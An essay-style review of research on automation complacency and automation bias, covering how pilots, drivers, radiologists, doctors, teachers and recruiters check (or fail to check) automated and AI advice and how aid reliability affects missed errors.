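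The low-prevalence effect matters for claim (a) because a component's errors are the reviewer's targets, and raising the component's reliability makes them rarer. At a reliability of 0.5, half the entries are wrong. At 0.99, one in a hundred is, the same proportion as in the harder condition of the 2005 experiment. A clerk with no telephone and no opinion about the software could still catch a smaller share of its errors after an upgrade, just because she had become used to finding nothing. How far d falls would depend on the kind of error. The participants in 1993 who only had to monitor still detected nearly every malfunction, probably because a malfunction on a display is easy to see once someone looks. A wrong digit in a long account number is harder to see, like a tool in a cluttered suitcase.

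A reviewer who spends an afternoon checking a usually reliable component alongside other duties faces all of these effects at once. If she misses an error, the miss alone is not enough to identify which effect caused it. Removing her other duties would end their competition for her attention but could leave her with a long, monotonous search for rare errors.

### Where drivers look when the car steers

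Partly automated cars have brought the problem from laboratories to ordinary users. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing this kind of driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. About half of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

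On average, drivers looked at the road less when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi pooled 37 measurements from 17 groups of drivers and found that gaze shifted away from areas that matter for driving by about half a standard deviation, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect. Some of the shift was towards the instrument panel, which could be a good sign if drivers were checking what the automation was doing. But when Vasta and Biondi analysed them separately, glances towards the road still fell, and glances off the road to places other than the instrument panel still rose. They found no sign of publication bias.

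The studies disagree by more than chance would explain. Several found no difference in where drivers looked. Dunn and colleagues followed two groups of drivers for at least a year. Drivers in the group of 30 spent more time with their eyes off the road when using automation, but those in the group of 120 did not. In a simulator study by He and colleagues, drivers with automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do. They seem to have used some of the attention they saved to drive more safely, as the makers of these systems intend.

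The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker still. In simulators, drivers did far more of them under automation, but that result comes from only three groups of drivers. On real roads, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Here Vasta and Biondi did find signs of publication bias. But many of the road studies had a researcher in the car or restricted phone use, so they may underestimate how often drivers do side tasks when alone.

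Experience may explain some of the disagreement. In two of the studies, only drivers who were already used to partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. Miller and Boyle found that drivers' glances away from the road became longer towards the end of a 40-minute drive with automation, but not of a manual one. Both patterns fit the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which people look away a little more each time nothing goes wrong, though each pattern rests on only one or two studies.

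Mental workload was about the same with and without automation. The simplest version of the attentional account has trouble explaining this, because it assumes that busy people shift attention from the automated task to demanding manual ones. A driver whose car is steering has no such manual task. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored with supervising and look for something else to do. Drivers therefore choose their own competing tasks, whereas in the cockpit simulation those tasks were part of the job.

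None of this measures missed failures. A short glance at the scenery on an empty road may do no harm, and the average shift does not distinguish such glances from long ones at a bad moment. Under American safety guidelines, a task is distracting if it takes single glances of more than two seconds or more than 12 seconds of glances in total, but these limits were developed for manual driving.

### Is checking less always complacency?

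Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers' use of detection rates as evidence of complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argued that a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, so they must sample each from time to time. The best sampling rate depends on how often a source fails and how serious a missed failure would be. Someone who samples a reliable source at the best rate will still miss some failures between looks, like the clerk who samples one invoice in fifty. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out the best rate and show that the person looked less often than that.

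If a fault stays visible on a gauge for ten seconds, an operator who glances at the gauge every 30 seconds will catch a third of the faults, and one who glances every 12 seconds will catch five-sixths. These proportions happen to be very close to the 33% and 82% in the 1993 experiment, so a fairly modest change in how often the operator looks could produce a difference of that size. If the automation misses one fault every five minutes, catching one extra fault every ten minutes requires 30 extra glances. They are worth making only if a missed fault does more damage than 30 interruptions to the operator's other tasks, which nobody can judge in a laboratory game.

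The objection is sound, and it means we can't infer, as people often do, that someone who missed a fault was complacent. But it has less force against the 1993 experiment than it might seem. For some participants in the constant-reliability condition, the automated routine missed more than four in ten malfunctions. With that many faults left to find, checking very rarely would be the best policy only if faults hardly mattered, and the experimenters had told participants to look for them.

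Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) also tried to provide such a standard. They used a simulated process-control task in which an automated aid diagnosed faults, and they could list exactly which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. They defined complacency as checking fewer readings than the list required, whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. This removes the circularity, because a person can be complacent even when nothing fails. But complete verification is a stricter standard than the best rate of sampling. When checks take time, verifying everything can be wasteful, as the previous section illustrates, so someone who skips some readings has not necessarily made a mistake.

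Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They regarded complacency as a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but is not one. If an investigator writes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning, the word does not explain why they missed it. Scientists normally explain a large concept by breaking it into smaller parts they can measure. Dekker and Hollnagel thought that writers on complacency tended to replace it with other large concepts, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which makes the explanation almost impossible to refute.

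Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had tied such concepts to specific measurements and had made predictions that could fail. The eye-tracking results support this reply. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers who missed the conflict looked at the traffic less than the others did. If they had looked at it as much, the result would have counted against the attentional account. Removing the manual tasks in 1993 was the same kind of test.

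The reply justifies using "complacency" for a recorded pattern of checking, but not for a crew's character, which is how accident reports often use it when nobody knows what the crew were looking at. A report would be more useful if it instead gave the crew's workload, the automation's past failures and the last time anyone checked the automation.

### Trust is a poor guide to checking

Complacency is better supported by evidence as a behaviour than as an attitude. If excessive trust made people stop checking, scores on a trust questionnaire should predict who checks least. Some studies do find a link. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), for example, found that people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively.

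Merritt and colleagues studied such attitudes in 475 online workers. They asked how much the workers generally trusted machines, whether they expected automation to be perfect, and whether they liked doing several things at once. They also used an older complacency questionnaire, which mostly concerns trust in particular technologies, and ten statements of their own, some about using automation to reduce one's workload and others about whether a busy person needs to monitor it. Finally, the workers read descriptions of several automated systems and estimated how often they would check each one under a heavy workload.

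Only the statements about monitoring predicted the answers. The correlation was −0.42, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Neither general trust in machines nor the older questionnaire was significantly related to the answers. Even the monitoring result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody in the study watched a real system, and people who say that monitoring matters will naturally say that they would monitor.

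The attentional account would predict this weak link between trust and checking. A clerk who distrusts the invoice software may still skim its entries because three suppliers are waiting, while a colleague who trusts it completely may check every figure on a quiet afternoon. A manager would learn little about how much either of them checks by asking how far they trust the software.

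## How wrong advice and missing alerts change a decision

A reviewer who looks at the evidence can still decide wrongly because of what the component has already shown her. A recommendation may end her search early or change how she reads an ambiguous sign. A missing alert can have a similar effect, because an invoice that has passed a check for duplicates looks safer than it would if there were no such check.

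Some of the earliest evidence came from flight simulators. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) simulated an emergency in which airline crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and pointed to one engine, while the ordinary instruments showed that the other was in worse condition. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine. With paper, 25% did, so the emergency was confusing even without automated advice.

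Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, later tested professional pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When a message on the cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire, nearly every pilot shut down the engine. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs that could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, however, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

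When asked why they had acted, 67% of the pilots remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots see what they expect to see. The pilots may instead have noticed nothing at the time and filled in the missing signs later, when they had to justify their decision. Either way, reviewers can sincerely report checks they never made, so an office can't find out how well its clerks check by asking them.

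### The same gauges with and without an aid

The study of the false fire alert had no comparison group of pilots who flew without the automated display. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment, published in 1999, that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew a simple simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and said which button to press. The researchers told this group that the monitor could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

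Each student faced 100 events. The monitor handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table gives the average number that students got right.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | No comparable figure |
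| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 97% detection rate without the monitor slightly overstates performance, because any response to the six unannounced events, even a wrong one, counted as noticing them.

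Aviation Today's article presented these figures as cause for alarm about cockpit design. It left out the table's last row, which shows that students with the monitor did better overall. The monitor helped with about 11 ordinary events per student, which more than made up for the harm it did on the 12 events it got wrong.

The result counts against the strong form of claim (c), that a person with a partly reliable component does worse than either would alone. But the students added almost nothing to the monitor, which would have scored 88 by itself. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors, but introduced about five errors on events it had handled correctly. An organisation that counted only the corrections would greatly overestimate how much its reviewers helped.

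### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A clerk who approves £8,100 for a £1,800 invoice may never have looked at the scan, or she may have read the £1,800 and assumed the software had found a second page. A clearer display of the scan would help only in the first case.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios, using 200 students in all. In one, an aircraft shakes and smells of smoke, the computer recommends shutting down engine 1, and the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students read how often each source was right and then chose which engine to shut down. If people discount evidence that contradicts a computer, the students should have favoured the computer, but on average they had no preference for either source. When one source was more reliable, they usually followed it. Two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced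 no overall preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at anything else. The scenarios only partly support this. They showed the students the conflicting evidence and gave its reliability in numbers, which rarely happens in a cockpit or an office, and the students had no other tasks.

Experiments that record what people look at give a more direct answer. Dietrich Manzey's group used a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that study followed a wrong diagnosis, as did 75% in another study by the same group. Most of those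 who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, which supports Skitka's explanation, but a minority had opened all of them.

Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people make commission errors in three ways. Some do not fully check the aid's advice. Some see that the readings contradict the aid but decide to believe the aid. Others open the right readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

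### Why people let the machine decide

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias: people save effort, they credit the machine with superior ability, and they share responsibility with it. Each has some support, but the 1999 experiment raises problems for all three.

Skitka told Aviation Today that "People like to take short cuts", and following an instruction is easier than reading four gauges. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators often depend on an aid they know is unreliable because it keeps their attention free for other work. In the 1999 experiment, however, students with the monitor were no better at their other task, keeping the marker on target, than students without it. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great.

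The second explanation is that people treat a computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Yet every student who had the monitor remembered that the gauges were accurate, and on average they thought the monitor announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed it when the gauges contradicted it, so a person can defer to a machine without explicitly believing that it is the better judge.

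Psychologists have long known that people try less hard when they share a task. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Students in the 1999 experiment who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). The correlations were roughly the same for the belief that the monitor improved their accuracy. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so those who had followed the monitor throughout may have described their behaviour rather than its cause.

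Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second human reviewer would reduce errors or, by sharing responsibility, make people more careless. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second person was told to watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no measurable difference either, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one on the screen. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students in advance reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

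The training result suggests that the two kinds of error need different remedies. A reviewer can remember the warning and check the gauge when she receives a wrong instruction, but she has no such cue when the monitor fails to announce an event, so she can catch it only by watching all the time.

### Diagnoses and instructions

Some aids only describe a problem, while others also recommend a response. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two kinds in 2001 with pilots whose simulated aircraft collected ice in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses. One aid showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Another group of pilots had no aid.

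Manzey and colleagues report that both aids increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found the same pattern in military command decisions in 2007.

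These results suggest that people are most easily misled when the machine does more of the task, but Manzey and colleagues found a similar extent of automation bias at three degrees of automation. Their study used 56 engineering students and three versions of the life-support aid. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers had expected the students to check less and follow more wrong diagnoses as the aid did more. The aids improved performance and reduced workload.

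The difference may come from how much the operator still had to work out. A pilot whose icing display shows only where the ice is must still choose a response, and she may notice the contradiction while choosing. In the life-support system, a wrong diagnosis largely determined the repair, so a list of actions added little to the mistake. If this is right, withholding the recommendation helps only where the diagnosis leaves a real decision to make. When software shows a clerk a wrong amount of £8,100, leaving her to press "approve" does little to prevent the error.

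### When no alert counts as evidence

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) were among the first professionals to use computer prompts on a large scale. The software marks areas that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The marks are supposed to draw attention to cancers the radiologist might overlook, but radiologists are not supposed to be reassured by an unmarked image.

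In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. They chose a set of mammograms with an unusually large number of cancers that the software had missed. Readers without the software's output detected 46% of the unmarked cancers, while readers with it detected 21%. Both groups saw the same images, and the software's only error on these cancers was to leave them unmarked.

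A missing prompt is evidence, which makes this result harder to judge. Suppose an invoice resembles one that the clerk paid last month, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a duplicate. Her software flags 90% of duplicates and 1% of legitimate invoices, and it has not flagged this one. The chance of a duplicate is now about 1%, so she is right to worry less. But if the supplier has changed its invoice numbers, and the software catches only 30% of such duplicates, the chance falls only to about 7%. A clerk who knows the software's overall detection rate but not where it is weak will worry too little about the duplicates it is most likely to miss.

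The mammogram readers had a similar problem. In ordinary screening, the software misses a smaller share of cancers, so they might have been right to take some reassurance from an unmarked image. The experiment's selection of cases made that habit look more harmful than it would usually be. But cancers the software leaves unmarked are also hard for people to detect, as the 46% detection rate shows. Real misses will therefore tend to occur where the reader is already unsure and a missing prompt could change the decision.

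Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe three ways this can happen. The reader may search less of the image. She may decide to recall a woman because of a suspicious area, then change her mind because the software has not marked it, even though the screening procedure forbids this change. Or she may, without noticing, start to need stronger signs than before, so that a faint shadow that would once have been enough for a recall now leads to one only if the software marks it. A record of where she looked or what she first decided would not show this third change.

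Prompts can also cause radiologists to miss cancers even when they don't rely on the software. To catch more cancers, designers usually have to accept more false prompts. Radiologists spend time working out why each false prompt is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. Alberdi and colleagues therefore object to calling every such miss over-reliance, since telling radiologists to trust the software less would not give them more time.

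Alberdi and colleagues also found that the errors could occur in readers who said they mistrusted the software, and that average results can hide these errors. Earlier studies had found that the prompts either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues' analysis showed that the prompts reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers and cases. An average effect of zero might mean that everyone ignores a component, or that it prevents about as many errors as it causes.

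### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them medical. They pooled results on clinical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors decide wrongly in 20% of cases without advice, wrong advice would bring that to about 25%.

Later studies of AI in mammography measured much larger gaps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, after showing them a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced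 46%.

Language models differ in that they give a fluent argument along with a diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they must have lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 23 percentage points.

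The doctors had just completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to read the recommendations. The model is now old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, so doctors who use them should receive bad advice less often. But there is little reason to expect doctors to resist bad advice better when they do receive it.

Neither of these studies shows how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because both compare wrong advice with correct advice. Part of each gap is the benefit of being told the right answer. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* by having 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts'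 accuracy overall. The rate of automation bias, counted only as cases in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate, was 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make their effect on accuracy worse.

The 7% is far below what the mammography results might suggest, partly because it excludes cases in which an expert was already wrong and the AI's error confirmed the mistake. The experts had also formed an opinion before they saw any advice, which may have given them some protection that a reviewer who sees the component's answer first would lack.

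### People who distrust machines

Other experiments found that people reject good automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, such as predictions of how well students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They forgave human mistakes more easily than the model's.

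In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical numerical advice and attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. Most participants moved their own estimates further towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made their estimates less accurate.

The two findings are compatible, because only Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the machine fail. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of good performance does. People may therefore trust a machine more than a person at first but lose that trust faster. If so, the clerk is most likely to follow bad advice before she has noticed any of the component's errors, and to reject good advice soon after she sees it make an obvious mistake.

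In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers correct a machine's mistake as readily as a colleague's. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Half of the teachers believed the mark came from a colleague and half believed it came from an AI system. Each teacher saw one of two versions and then decided on a mark. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, as the news site Silicon Canals describes it, one answer was correct and the student deserved 2.

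Teachers were more likely to leave an unfairly harsh mark in place when they thought an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They did so even though they said they distrusted AI (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* gave every teacher a list stating which of the five answers were correct, so nobody had to search for evidence. Correcting the mark took the same work whether it was attributed to the AI or to a colleague, so saving effort cannot explain the difference. Nor can shared responsibility, since the teacher could share it in both cases. Teachers may instead have assumed that the AI was consistent or had a hidden reason for its mark, but not assumed the same of a colleague.

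This seems to conflict with Skitka's scenarios, in which people who had the evidence in front of them did not favour the computer. Her students had read exactly how reliable each source was, whereas the teachers had to guess how well the AI graded. Without a reliability figure, people may rely on a general idea of what machines are good at. But the teachers were marking an imaginary student for a 50-cent donation to charity, and they might take more care over a real student who could complain.

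Sometimes no evidence contradicts the advice. In a hiring experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally well qualified. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one race, people tended to favour it too. A reviewer of any single choice would find nothing to correct, because each recommended candidate was qualified, and the bias would appear only in a comparison of many decisions.

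### What decides which way people err

Whether people follow advice depends partly on the consequences of acting on it. In Skitka's nuclear scenario, the computer and the gauges gave conflicting indications of whether the reactor was overheating. The students mostly wanted to shut down, whichever source indicated it. They followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer did not. In the car scenario, they were inclined to pull over in a safe neighbourhood even when the advice came from the less reliable source, but not in a dangerous one.

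Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a preference for acting when in doubt. Automated alarms usually call for action, as the false fire message in the cockpit did. This preference cannot explain missed events, where people did nothing, or the teachers, who accepted a mark they could have changed. But it suggests that a clerk will readily obey a false flag if that only means holding a payment for a day, and will look for reasons to dismiss it if obeying means an argument with an important supplier.

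The time available also matters. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots who saw contradictory information took longer to make a diagnosis and checked more readings. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant readings and made less accurate diagnoses, and contradictory information made these effects worse.

In a field experiment on screening proposals for new ventures and products, screeners who engaged more deeply with an AI recommendation to fail a proposal on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when the AI supplied a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), which reports the experiment, used mouse movements to measure engagement. Overrides can be wrong, however, and a sceptical screener who rejects sound recommendations may look as diligent in the records as one who catches real errors.

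## Whether more reliable automation makes missed errors worse

Most of the experiments described so far used a single aid of fixed quality. To test the three versions of the half-trust claim, researchers have to vary the aid's reliability and see how well reviewers catch its errors.

### Catching fewer errors as reliability rises

The best support for claim (a), that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as reliability rises, comes from simulated cockpits, where people watch an automated system while doing other work by hand. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the automation's reliability in such a task in 1993. People tended to catch a smaller share of its failures as it became more reliable, but the study found no level of reliability low enough to eliminate complacency, and even fairly unreliable automation reduced people's attention somewhat.

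*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) tested automation about as reliable as real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, especially when the display was complex. Monitoring of highly reliable systems also kept getting worse as people gained experience, so an hour-long experiment may underestimate the effect on someone who does the job for years. Bailey and his supervisor, Mark Scerbo, reported the same effect of reliability in a 2007 article.

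*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* compared three alert systems, using simulated recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour. One had low reliability, one had high reliability, and one made a single error. No participant caught that error, but the result rests on one alert, which may have been unusually convincing. Participants reported the same trust in all three conditions, whereas Bailey found that trust rose with reliability and that monitoring got worse as trust rose.

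Some experiments seem to conflict with claim (a), but one such result, from Wiegmann, Rich and colleagues, is compatible with it. They found that people adapted well to different levels of reliability, which means that people checked good automation less than bad automation. The result conflicts only with the further assumption that people who check less are making a mistake.

Claim (a) also has some support where people receive advice. In the experiment on military command decisions, Rovira and colleagues used aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. People made the correct decision 89% of the time without an aid, but only 70% of the time when an aid gave them wrong advice. For aids that recommended a decision, wrong advice did more harm when the aid was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*,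 which also used an 80%-reliable aid, people were slower and less accurate when the aid was wrong. Many probably sensed a conflict and still made the wrong choice.

### The 70% estimate

The widely cited figure of about 70% reliability concerns overall performance rather than detection. It comes from a 2007 review of experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids, in which Wickens and Dixon fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to how much better or worse people did with it than without it. Below about 70%, the line showed people doing worse with the aid than on their own.

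The standard error was 14 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 97%. The data therefore show that aids go from harmful to helpful as they become more reliable, but give little indication of where that change happens.

The relationship was also stronger when people had a lot to do. Someone with time to spare can check the raw evidence and ignore a poor aid, so it does little harm, but someone with three tasks relies on the aid to free her attention for the other two and so repeats its errors. A clerk with a quiet afternoon could probably use software that was right only 60% of the time without paying more wrong invoices than usual, though she would gain nothing from it.

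The crossing point also depends on how well people do alone. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases without an aid, a share k when the aid is right, and a share w when it is wrong. The aid breaks even at a reliability of

(h − w) / (k − w).

In Rovira and colleagues' data, accuracy was 89% without the aid (h) and 70% when the aid was wrong (w). With those figures, the aid would break even at 63% reliability if people were always right when the aid was right, and at 70% if they were right 97% of the time in those cases. The same formula gives about 77% for the students in the 1999 flight experiment, who did worse when their monitor was wrong. These estimates are rough because people would probably behave differently with a better or worse aid, but they show why a single threshold can't apply to every task.

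Task difficulty also changes the result. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 set of experiments, participants classified shapes with aids of high or low reliability. When the shapes were difficult, participants asked for help more often and let it influence them more. Valid advice then made them more efficient, but unreliable advice could hinder them.

The 70% figure marks the point where an aid's benefits and harms balance on average. The harms, including automation bias, occur both below and above it. The students in the 1999 experiment, for example, did better overall with their monitor but still followed most of its wrong instructions. An aid that passes 70% can still be unsafe, since a few serious errors can outweigh many small gains.

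*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the reliability below which people would do better to ignore an aid at around 75%. It reports that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may continue to depend on it below that threshold.

### Doctors whose AI stopped working

In a trial published in November 2026, the AI became less accurate while doctors were using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed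 a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first group to 58% in the last. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because half of the doctors classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these initial answers did not fall significantly. The doctors became less accurate only after the AI advised them.

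When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 doctors mentioned a decline in the AI. When asked directly about changes, 18 said it had become less reliable. The early decline would have been hard to see, because nobody told the doctors which answers were right. If their errors were unrelated, a doctor who is right on eight recordings in ten would disagree with the AI about three times in the first group and four times in the second. In the last group she would disagree about eight times in ten, yet most doctors still didn't report a problem.

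The doctors' ratings may explain this. Those who answered first became less confident in their answers as the trial went on, although the answers were no worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI.

In the last group of recordings, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer were 52% accurate in their final answers, while those who saw the AI's answer first were 65% accurate. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so the difference may not recur in another trial.

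The trial cannot test claim (a), because the AI made only one error in the first group. It counts against claim (b) over the range it covered, since the doctors made more wrong diagnoses as the AI got worse. But every doctor used the good AI first, and doctors who had started with the bad one might have been more suspicious of it.

The trial supports the weaker form of claim (c). With the AI at 90%, the doctors did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the three later groups, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors without its advice. Schlicker and colleagues found no group in which doctors with the AI did worse than both the AI alone and doctors without it.

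When the AI worked, the doctors' changes lost about 9 correct diagnoses per 100. When it failed completely, they saved 58. As a rough estimate, their review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was in that failed state for more than about one case in eight. Few hospitals would keep using a system that failed that often, and a separate check for malfunctions could catch a complete failure at less cost.

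### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known evidence that better AI can make people perform worse comes from Dell'Acqua's recruitment experiment, which tested his U-shaped model. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and gave each of them 44 job applications. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability. The recruiters had to judge this ability from details such as education and decide whom to interview, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

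Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI roughly how accurate their system was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help. The results below come from the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Most of the figures are calculated from his regression estimates.

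| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system clearly put in more effort, spending about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, though they did not open significantly more of the candidates' details. The effect on decisions was much weaker. The 75% and 85% groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua's main result uses a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher than the 85% group (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

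Popular accounts have overstated the result. Ethan Mollick wrote in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI "or no AI at all". In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with no AI.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the two groups' instructions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters were told that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". These words may have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did. If so, a more modest description of the better system might have kept them alert. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time.

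The averages in the table can also be split into two kinds of mistake. In every 100 applications, recruiters with the 75% system must have followed about one wrong recommendation and overturned about 23 correct ones, while those with the 85% system followed about seven wrong ones and overturned about 18 correct ones. By this estimate, recruiters with the better AI missed more of its errors, as claim (b) predicts, but those with the weaker AI rejected more good advice, so total mistakes were about the same. The split may be unreliable, because it implies that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker system's errors, which seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

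Recruiters with more hiring experience gained more than novices from the 75% accurate system, but less from the nearly perfect one. The experienced recruiters seem to have been more willing to overrule the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong often enough.

### Why the pair falls short of the better partner

Collins instead concludes from the same figures that the company would have done best to remove the recruiters. With a recruiter in charge, 74% of decisions were correct, compared with the 85% the system would have got right alone.

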